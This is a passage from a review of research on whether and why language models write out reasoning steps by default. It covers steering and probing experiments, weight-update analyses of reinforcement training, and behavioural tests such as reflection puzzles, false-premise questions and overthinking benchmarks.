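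Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This could happen even if the model does represent types of reasoning. The dataset determined the label, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the label.

Their steering test is more informative. When they pushed the model from one type of reasoning towards another, five of 20 random directions worked at least as well as the direction they had found. Probes that compare explicit reasoning with direct answers can also fail to isolate reasoning, since the two kinds of response differ in wording and length too.

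### Starting written steps with one feature

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that raising a single feature could change whether a model wrote out steps. They gave six models the same questions with a direct prompt and with a step-by-step prompt, and looked for features that differed between the two at the first token of the response. They then raised these features on separate questions to see which improved the responses. In the final test, they used the direct prompt and raised the chosen feature only at the first token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for three of the models.

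| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, feature raised | Direct prompt, difference of averages added | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 | 74.0 | 16.2 | 78.1 |

Llama's average response grew from 17 tokens to 83, still well below the 234 it wrote with the step-by-step prompt. The Qwen model wrote out steps even though an instruction in its prompt turned thinking off. The ordinary steering vector, in the fourth column, worked well only for Llama.

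The feature was most active early in a response and then faded, which is consistent with opening cues being important. Raising it may work largely by changing the first token, which would give it much the same effect as prefilling. When He and colleagues had a model restate the problem with words like "First" and "Next" but no calculation, the feature was less active than with the direct prompt, so it doesn't simply track the vocabulary of reasoning.

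They also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B throughout its responses to the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average response grew slightly, from 421 tokens to 479. Suppressing 25 features at every token could also damage the model in ways unrelated to reasoning, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Raising the feature didn't help on GPQA, a set of hard science questions where the step-by-step prompt often lowered accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that rotating one hidden state per question made a model write steps under a direct prompt only when the question required them. These experiments show that a small internal change can override a default. He and colleagues tested models that had already been through later training, so their results don't show whether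 that training created the feature or the base model already had it.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. Their method, which they call constructive model diffing, compares two models by trying to build the difference between them out of parts that people can interpret.

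The experiments used nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied reinforcement directly to Qwen base models. DeepSeek made another four by distilling R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went through both supervised training on reasoning examples and reinforcement.

Venhoff and colleagues began by looking for categories of reasoning. They collected about 430,000 sentences from responses to about 12,000 questions on many subjects, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They trained autoencoders on these averages and chose ones with only 5 to 15 features, so that each feature would cover a broad category. They used a language model to name the categories from example sentences, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". When they retrained one of the autoencoders from five random starting points,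 about 93% of the features matched between runs.

Next, they trained one steering vector per category in the base model. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's responses and found the positions where its most likely next token differed from the one in the text. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. They then adjusted that category's vector, and a small network that set its strength, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

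The third step was to generate new responses with a hybrid of the two models. Both models predict each token, and if their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model, which then generates the token.

Finally, they measured how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closed:

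gap closed = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

With ORZ-32B on GSM8K, the base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for each pair, and its last column gives the average gap closed across MATH500, GSM8K and a set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed on MATH500 (%) | Average gap closed (%) |
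|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7 | −1.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distilled | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforced | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforced | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 | 80.8 |
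| ORZ-7B | Reinforced | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 | 62.2 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforced | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 | 19.9 |

The hybrids for the reinforced models closed an average of 76% of the gap while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but their scores average about 8% across the four distilled models and 11% only if QwQ is included.

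Controls on two of the reinforced pairs showed that the gains depended on the vectors. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid perform worse than the base model alone.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use forms of reasoning its base model already has, while distillation adds new forms or changes existing ones.

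#### Does reinforcement mainly teach when to reason?

The strongest support comes from the pairs that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, steering added 20.7 points when the reasoning model was ORZ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and 5.4 points when it was the distilled R1-Distill-32B. The two reasoning models scored within two points of each other, so a difference in final ability can't explain the larger gain with ORZ-32B.

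However, the hybrid gets more help from the reasoning model than the word "when" suggests. It compares the base model with the reasoning model at every token and steers wherever they disagree, so the reasoning model in effect checks each word before the base model writes it. Choosing among 15 categories conveys less than four bits of information, far too little to specify an answer, but the check also conveys information. When steering at random positions instead, the hybrid for ORZ-1.5B did worse than the base model, and the one for ORZ-32B closed 28% of the gap.

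A further control could use no vectors and simply replace the base model's most likely token with its second most likely at the same positions. Meng, Huang and colleagues found that a reinforced model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three, so this substitution alone might account for part of the gain.

The prompts also differed. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only "Q:", the question and "A:". Some of the gap may come from the prompt, since layout alone greatly changed a Qwen base model's scores in Liu and colleagues' tests. Steering may partly restore the step-by-step reasoning that a better prompt would have brought out, which would be a change in the default and not a gain in ability.

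The reinforced and distilled groups differ in more than training method. ORZ-1.5B scored 58.6% on MATH500, compared with 93.4% for the distilled model of the same size, so its hybrid had a much smaller gap to close. Two of the distilled models also started from different kinds of base model, one from Llama and one from a Qwen model specialised in maths. Distillation also copies another model's wording, so many disagreements may be about style, and a vector trained to imitate that style does not necessarily improve the mathematics.

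The categories may not have worked well for some distilled models. On MATH500, restating the problem and short remarks about the model's own thinking accounted for 99% of the steering with R1-Distill-14B, so that hybrid was in effect using two vectors. With ORZ-7B, the three most common categories accounted for only 69%. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery for distilled models could reflect limits of their vectors as well as new forms of reasoning.

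The method also left 40% to 50% of the MATH500 gap unexplained for the two larger reinforced models. Overall, the results are good evidence that reinforcement relies heavily on behaviour the base model can already produce, but weaker evidence that reinforcement teaches only when to use that behaviour.

### An existing direction with a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one behaviour, backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, steering the base model closed none of the gap for this pair.

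Researchers had the distilled model write reasoning traces and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both the base model and the distilled model over these traces. For each model, they computed a steering vector by comparing average activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking with average activations elsewhere. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

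When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The effect was about as strong as with the distilled model's own vector. The direction already existed in the base model, but adding either vector caused backtracking only in the distilled model.

Distillation can use something the base model already represents and still build a new connection from that representation to behaviour. Finding a similar direction in the base model is therefore not enough to show that the base model already had the behaviour.

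Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector worked better than vectors taken from other kinds of reasoning sentence, and its effect did not come just from directly raising the probability of "wait". Random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, though. The direction was a poor probe because it was active throughout much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. They studied only one distilled model, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement reuses directions in the same way.

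### Does a model plan how long to reason?

Other probes test for a decision made before any reasoning appears. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning passage to predict how many tokens the model would write before closing it. On new problems from MATH, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 across several reasoning models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models plan the length in advance.

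Researchers computed a steering vector for each difficulty level by subtracting the model's average internal state on the easiest problems from its average on problems at that level. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and grew longer as the problems got harder. Subtracting this shared direction while a model ran shortened its reasoning and usually lowered its accuracy. Adding it lengthened the reasoning and raised average accuracy on three maths tests by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

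Part of the effect occurred because adding the direction made the token that ends the reasoning passage less likely, so the model kept reasoning. The length of the final reply did not change.

Sheng and colleagues built the direction from easy and hard problems, so it may represent the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty rather than a planned number of tokens. Steering could then lengthen reasoning by raising that estimate.

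#### Another model can predict the length

*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) provides a check on the planning interpretation. It used the activations of a small Qwen3 model, which processed each question without generating any text, to predict the length of other models' responses. On a set of programming problems, the predictions explained 71% to 75% of the variation in the logarithm of length. Sheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 for one of their models, which corresponds to about 71%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets and measures differ. The small model can't contain another model's plan, so predicting length accurately doesn't require one.

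Length depends mostly on the problem. In Milios and Pal's data, differences between problems accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in a reasoning model's log length, and the rest came from differences between repeated attempts at the same problem. Difficulty explained about half of the variation on some maths and programming sets, but less than a fifth on general-knowledge questions. The small model must therefore pick up more than difficulty, perhaps including the kind of working a question requires.

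Predictions were worst for differences between models on the same question. A better test for planning would be whether a probe on a model's own activations can predict those differences after controlling for the question.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's responses followed human ratings of difficulty more closely at higher reasoning settings. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched models that lacked reasoning training. Difficulty was no easier to read from the reasoning models just before the response began. Both kinds of model may therefore detect a hard problem equally well but differ in what they do next.

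*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction associated with this decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the reversed choice in its written reasoning. This is better evidence of an early decision than a length probe provides, because the study predicted a specific choice and tested whether changing the model's activations changed that choice. But the decision to call a tool may not work like the decision to write out reasoning steps.

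### Comparing thinking and no-thinking modes

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In thinking mode, the model wrote its usual reasoning passage. In no-thinking mode, they forced that passage to be empty, so the model went straight to its solution. No-thinking responses could still contain written steps, so the comparison is not between explicit reasoning and a direct answer.

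Researchers trained separate autoencoders for thinking and no-thinking modes and looked at the 100 tokens with the strongest feature activations. In thinking mode, one feature accounted for 82% of these tokens on easy problems and 100% on hard ones. In no-thinking mode, the leading feature accounted for 37% on easy problems and 100% on hard ones. The main thinking feature was active during trial calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see", while the main no-thinking feature was active mostly on mathematical notation.

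Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model uses a stable set of features in thinking mode but adapts its features to the problem in no-thinking mode. However, the two autoencoders had different training texts and settings, so they may account for some of the contrast. The responses also differed in wording, the same problem that affected Sahoo and colleagues' probe. A fairer test would run one shared autoencoder on both modes just before the response begins.

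Suppressing any of three highly active features during thinking made responses more repetitive and up to 454% longer, and the model almost stopped putting its final answers in the required format. The features clearly matter, but the result doesn't show that they are specific to reasoning, because disrupting any highly active part of a model could cause this kind of breakdown.

### One dominant direction of weight change

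Activations differ from one token to the next, whereas a change in the weights applies to everything the model reads and writes. Subtracting a weight matrix before training from the same matrix after training gives the update, written ΔW. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks the update into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ give the sizes of the parts, largest first. Each part is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3) give a matrix with the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). If the input is the hidden state (a, b), this matrix computes a + 3b and outputs that number times (2, 1). A rank-one update therefore computes one weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and moves the output along one direction.

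This change is compact. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries, but its largest rank-one component can be described with about 10,000 numbers.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only this largest part of each update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. They report that doing so recovered over 99% of reinforcement's gains in reasoning across 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

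That figure may overstate how much of the gain survives, because Cai and colleagues measure the rank-one model's accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy, with an average of 99.17%. If training raises a model from 60% to 80% and the rank-one version scores 79.2%, that version has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of the gain. If the base model had started at 75%, the same score would be only 84% of the gain. The result is still striking, because the rank-one version leaves out almost all the detail of the update.

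Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more parts of the update to recover their gains than reinforcement did, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that supervised training on reasoning changes next-token probabilities at far more positions than reinforcement does.

#### A nearly straight path through training

The dominant direction also changed in a regular way during reinforcement. Cai and colleagues fitted a linear relation between the direction at successive checkpoints and the model's accuracy. The relation explained an average of 91% of the variation. However, a good fit is easier to get when each direction has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints.

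A stronger test is to predict the final weight update from the early part of a reinforcement run. One study did this, then added the predicted update to the base model instead of finishing the run. This made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. Reinforcement therefore seems to set the direction of the weight change early, then mostly move the weights further in that direction.

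#### Why a compact change need not be simple

The rank-one result applies to each weight matrix separately, so it does not show that reinforcement turns up a single control for reasoning. A model with 28 layers and seven large matrices per layer would have 196 such changes, each measuring something different and pushing in its own direction. The output of one also affects what the next one measures.

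A single rank-one change can have different effects in different contexts. In the small example, the push depends on a + 3b, which varies with the hidden state, so it could be large at the start of a maths problem and close to zero in a greeting. Later layers are nonlinear, so a small push can also change the next token, and with it the rest of the response.

An update's compactness doesn't show whether it changes a habit, such as how often the model starts reasoning, or adds an ability, such as slightly more reliable reasoning at each step. Prefilling the base model and the rank-one model with the same opening would help distinguish the two.

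## Behavioural tests that leave the model free to choose how to answer

The simplest way to find a model's default is to give it a question with no instructions on how to answer, then read the response. Probing the model or analysing its weight changes can't replace this test, because a model can internally represent a problem as hard and still answer it in two words. The test works best when researchers also check the responses for written steps. Many studies record only whether the answer was right, so their results don't separate the model's default from its ability.

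### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people wrongly say the ball costs 10 cents. This puzzle is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question an answer that comes to mind easily. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new problems of this kind and gave them to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also tested 455 people.

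In one of the new problems, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. If the camera costs c, the potato costs c + 1, so 2c + 1 = 1.40 and c is 20 cents. The tempting answer is 40 cents, from subtracting $1 from the total, but the potato would then cost $1.40 on its own. In another type of problem, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the question is how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets. The right answer is 7 hours, though 4 is tempting. In the third type, something doubles in size every day, and the question is when it had reached half its final size.

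| Who answered | Right (%) | Tempting wrong answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) | Responses with written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 | almost 0 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 | 97 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 85 |

Davinci-003 typically replied with a phrase such as "30 days", while ChatGPT-3.5 set up an equation and solved it. Hagendorff and colleagues counted both the correct answers and the responses that showed steps, which makes this one of the clearest records of a default changing between two models.

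Misreading the problems does not explain davinci-003's failures. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reworded the problems to remove the trap, for example by dropping the phrase "more than". The model then got between 86% and 100% right, depending on the problem type. This shows only that it could solve the easier problem it had been answering by mistake, not that it could solve the harder one.

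The algebra row helps separate the habit of writing steps from skill. If ChatGPT-3.5 had differed from davinci-003 only in how often it wrote steps, it would have scored about 27%, because davinci-003 was right 28% of the time when it wrote them. The new habit alone would therefore explain about 22 of the 54 points between the two models. This figure is rough because algebra suits some of the problems better than others. When Hagendorff and Fabi prompted davinci-003 with "Let's think step by step", it got only 18% right and still gave the tempting answer 71% of the time. ChatGPT-4 was right far more often than ChatGPT-3.5 despite writing steps less often, so its improvement must come from something else.

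#### What happened between davinci-003 and ChatGPT?

According to Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human ratings for davinci-003, the model was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model built from those ratings. It still wrote no steps on any of the 150 problems. People sometimes overlook this preference training, describing davinci-003 as untuned and crediting ChatGPT's steps to instruction tuning.

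The preference training had changed its responses in other ways. In Scale's tests, its summaries were about 65% longer than those of its predecessor, davinci-002. When asked for a single sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with davinci-002's 23. It also explained its reasoning reliably on request. Training on raters' preferences can therefore lengthen a model's responses without making it write out steps by default on puzzles, even when it can explain its reasoning if asked.

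Hagendorff and colleagues point out that OpenAI says it made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, so a larger network is an unlikely cause of the change. Something in the chat training probably changed the default, but OpenAI has not published the data. In part of that training, people wrote both sides of a conversation, and they may have written out their reasoning when playing the assistant. The prompt layout also changed, because ChatGPT places each request inside a conversation, whereas davinci-003 continues plain text. Experiments on other models have shown that layout alone can change how a response opens.

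OpenAI may also have trained ChatGPT on similar puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how much that could help by putting solved puzzles in davinci-003's prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on the jacket type from 2% to 92%, and 30 raised it on the bat-and-ball type from 0% to about 78%. A model can therefore learn to avoid these traps with almost no reasoning. But familiarity with the answers would not explain why ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out steps 97% of the time, unless the training examples also included written steps.

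#### Questions with a false assumption

The same researchers wrote 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a disguised mistake, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. Davinci-003 accepted the mistake 72% of the time and corrected it 18% of the time, even though it could answer follow-up questions about the relevant facts. ChatGPT-3.5 corrected 74% of the mistakes, ChatGPT-4 corrected 88%, and people corrected 26%.

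The ChatGPT models did this without writing any reasoning first. They improved about as much on the illusions as on the puzzles, so the change to explicit reasoning was only part of a broader change in how these models respond. An instruction to check for invalid assumptions raised davinci-003's score from 18% to 54%, which suggests that it, too, had an ability it rarely used, in this case the ability to object to the question.

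### Later versions of the tests

Newer models have made the original puzzles too easy to be informative. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) used the doubling problems but left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because it was nearly perfect on them. By then the problems had been public for some time, so o1 may have been trained on them.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, told each of several more recent models to play hundreds of different people, some of whom were supposed to be unreflective, and gave it an existing four-question reflection test and a newly assembled one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its separate thinking turned off, played 471 people in each of four runs and answered all eight questions correctly every time, even when the prompt described an unreflective person. Real people gave the tempting wrong answer to about 41% of the new questions.

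Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, gave the tempting answer to about a quarter of the new questions. It was probably better at playing someone who gets them wrong, rather than worse at the questions themselves, so wrong answers given in role-play are hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.6's perfect scores are more informative because it achieved them despite instructions that pointed the other way. However, the scores measure whether the answers were right, not whether the model wrote out its steps. The questions may also have appeared in the training data, since between 5% and 32% of the human participants had already come across each of the "new" questions.

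#### When a familiar puzzle loses its trick

A better check for contamination is to change a well-known puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In the original of one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

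Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles. The more accurately the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version.

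These models had thinking turned off, and the prompt asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. That left little room for reasoning, so the results show that a high score on a famous kind of puzzle can come from recall, but not how the models would have answered without those restrictions. The bat-and-ball problem is just as famous, so a fair repeat of the reflection tests would include versions without the trap. Davinci-003 did well on such versions, but current models might look for a trap that isn't there.

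#### False assumptions with thinking on and off

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) is the closest update to the semantic illusion tests. The researchers took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests around each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. They ran six models with reasoning on, and again with it off or at its lowest setting.

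Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. The models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and they gave in more often when the request sounded more certain. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy on true claims. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones, so part of its gain on false claims came from disagreeing more often in general.

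Explicit reasoning therefore helps much less here than it does on arithmetic. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims and found that the reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, followed by a small factual error that later steps relied on. There are ways to detect such an error in a calculation, such as substituting the result back into the equation, but usually none for a wrong "fact" about a medicine.

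### The default depends on the kind of question

ChatGPT habitually showed its steps on some tasks but not others. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave it each question in one of three ways: with closing words such as "the answer is" to push it to answer at once, with no instruction, or with "Let's think step by step". In the last two conditions, the model could write freely before being prompted again for its final answer. The table gives its accuracy on six of the twelve tasks.

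| Task | Pushed to answer at once | No instruction | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| Working out dates | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |
| Joining last letters | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |

On GSM8K, ChatGPT did as well with no instruction as when asked for steps, because it was already writing them. The last-letter task asks for the last letter of each word in a name, joined together, so "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". ChatGPT answered 70.4% of these correctly when told to go step by step but almost none without that instruction, which shows that a model can have the ability to reason through a task without tending to do so.

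The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT wrote useful steps unasked. If a response with steps is right 70.4% of the time and one without is right 1.0% of the time, a score of 2.6% means about 2% of responses had steps. The same calculation gives about 89% of responses for dates and all of them for GSM8K. It assumes that unprompted steps are as good as prompted ones, and it doesn't work for CommonsenseQA because steps don't help there.

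When ChatGPT had to track who was holding which ball after three swaps, it named the wrong ball without writing out any steps. The problem needs steps as much as a word problem does, so whether ChatGPT reasoned by default didn't depend on how much reasoning would help. It seems to have depended on what the question looked like.

#### Had ChatGPT memorised an instruction?

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on arithmetic datasets with an instruction to reason step by step, and that the model then behaved as if the instruction were present when given similar questions without it. They call this explanation plausible but had no access to the training data.

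One of their own examples supports part of the idea. When asked how many punches a boxer throws in a fight, ChatGPT repeated each calculation inside double angle brackets, an unusual notation used in GSM8K's published solutions. ChatGPT had therefore very probably trained on those solutions or on text copied from them. But training on worked solutions would be enough to produce the habit, even if ChatGPT had not memorised an instruction.

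The reflection tests are evidence against a narrow version of the conjecture, in which the habit of writing out steps applies only to the datasets used in training. Hagendorff and colleagues used new problems, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote steps for 97% of them, so the habit must have extended at least to unfamiliar puzzles that look like school mathematics. The two studies may also have used different versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI was updating at the time.

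Preference training might also explain the pattern. Raters can follow the steps of a worked sum and may reward them, but they may see no reason to reward written-out steps for a letter puzzle. Researchers would need a model with open training data to separate these explanations. They could add worked solutions for one kind of task to that data, then count the steps the model writes on other kinds.

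### Why asking for steps now adds little

If a model already writes out its reasoning steps, asking for them should change little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GSM8K with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, Mathstral, is specialised in mathematics, and the other two are general.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with worked examples from GSM8K |
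|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The added sentence raised scores by about two points for Mathstral and Qwen. Kojima and colleagues found a much larger gain in 2022, but they compared it with a prompt that forced an immediate answer, so part of the apparent decline in its benefit comes from a fairer baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT, the sentence raised the score by 30 points compared with forcing an immediate answer, but lowered it compared with giving no instruction.

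Llama still gained 14 points. One problem was to find how much water remains after someone spills a liter of one drink while mixing two. Llama opened with "16 liters", began to explain, reached the correct 15, and then reasoned back to 16. A response like this contains plenty of reasoning, but it is still a direct answer because the answer comes before the steps. Counting the responses that contain working would not separate direct answers like this one from responses that reason first.

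Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a closely related model, wrote out its reasoning steps before answering and scored 79.2% when Wu and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. Meta may have changed the model's default behaviour between versions, or the two groups may have formatted their prompts differently. Either way, a default measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

Worked examples, the original 2022 method, lowered the scores of both models that already reasoned well. Mathstral lost almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model by making it adopt someone else's style. Their evidence is good, because Mathstral lost almost nothing when the examples were its own solutions (83.6% with 16 of them). GSM8K's solutions are short, so using them as examples probably led the models to replace a good way of working with a terser one.

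Developers often test new models with worked examples in the prompt. If the examples lower a model's performance, a new method that removes them will seem to add reasoning ability when it only lets the model answer in its usual way.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) also found that prompting models to reason in steps added little, and that small models often began with phrases such as "Let's break this down into steps" without being asked. It concludes that the models picked up this habit in pretraining. That may be right for some of them, but they would behave the same way if they had learned it in instruction tuning.

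A small gain from the prompt doesn't prove that steps are the default, because the gain would also be small if the model ignored the request or if steps didn't help on the task. Reading the responses reveals whether the model uses steps by default, and Pushkin and colleagues' example from Llama shows why this check is worthwhile.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

With reasoning models, the question becomes how many steps the model writes, rather than whether it writes any. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) compares thinking and non-thinking responses on problems of adjustable difficulty. The table gives results for Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 14 models tested. The date problems require calculations such as finding the date 1,000 days from now, and get harder from level 1 to level 5.

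| Problems | Accuracy without thinking (%) | Accuracy with thinking (%) | Words without thinking | Words with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade maths | 97.4 | 100.0 | 47 | 320 |
| Fifth-grade maths | 76.0 | 90.4 | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 | 91.5 | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

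Thinking made the model write about seven times as much on first-grade maths but raised its score by less than three points. The model did adjust its length to the problem, writing three times as much on GSM8K, but its responses were long even on the easier problems. Without thinking, its responses to first-grade problems still averaged 47 words, so they usually included some explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that thinking brought negligible benefits on tasks that mostly require recalling or finding a fact, whatever their difficulty. On simple reasoning tasks, thinking helped models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters much more than larger ones. Whether steps are excessive therefore depends on the model as well as the question, because a small model may need to write out what a large one can do in a single pass.

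#### How much thinking does a meter need?

In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. They included most of these questions only after another model had answered them correctly all eight times it tried. Models scored around 95% or more without thinking, which left almost no room for thinking to improve their scores.

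Average thinking length ranged from 154 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 3,303 for Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 706, and Qwen3-235B averaged 1,632. Magistral was right 95.7% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-OSS-120B at 97.1%. Since a model can reason at length on hard problems and still be brief on easy ones, long reasoning about a steel rod is a result of particular training choices, not an unavoidable consequence of being able to reason.

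Turning thinking off is a poor remedy, since Qwen3-235B scored 55.5% on the benchmark's hard problems with thinking and 18.9% without. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried training methods, prompts and routers (programs that decide which mode to use for each question), but these often improved results on one half of the benchmark and worsened them on the other.

Even when reasoning is useful, much of it comes after the model has reached its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) analysed full reasoning traces from five models and found that they wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching the final answer, as they checked it, rephrased it or derived it again. Not all of this is wasted, because only hindsight shows which checks would leave the answer unchanged. Checks are clearly unnecessary only when they almost never change the answer, as with first-grade sums.

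These results are consistent with long reasoning spreading from harder questions to easy ones, since reward doesn't encourage it on questions that a model always gets right. But the tests compare finished models, so they can't show how models came to reason at length on easy questions.

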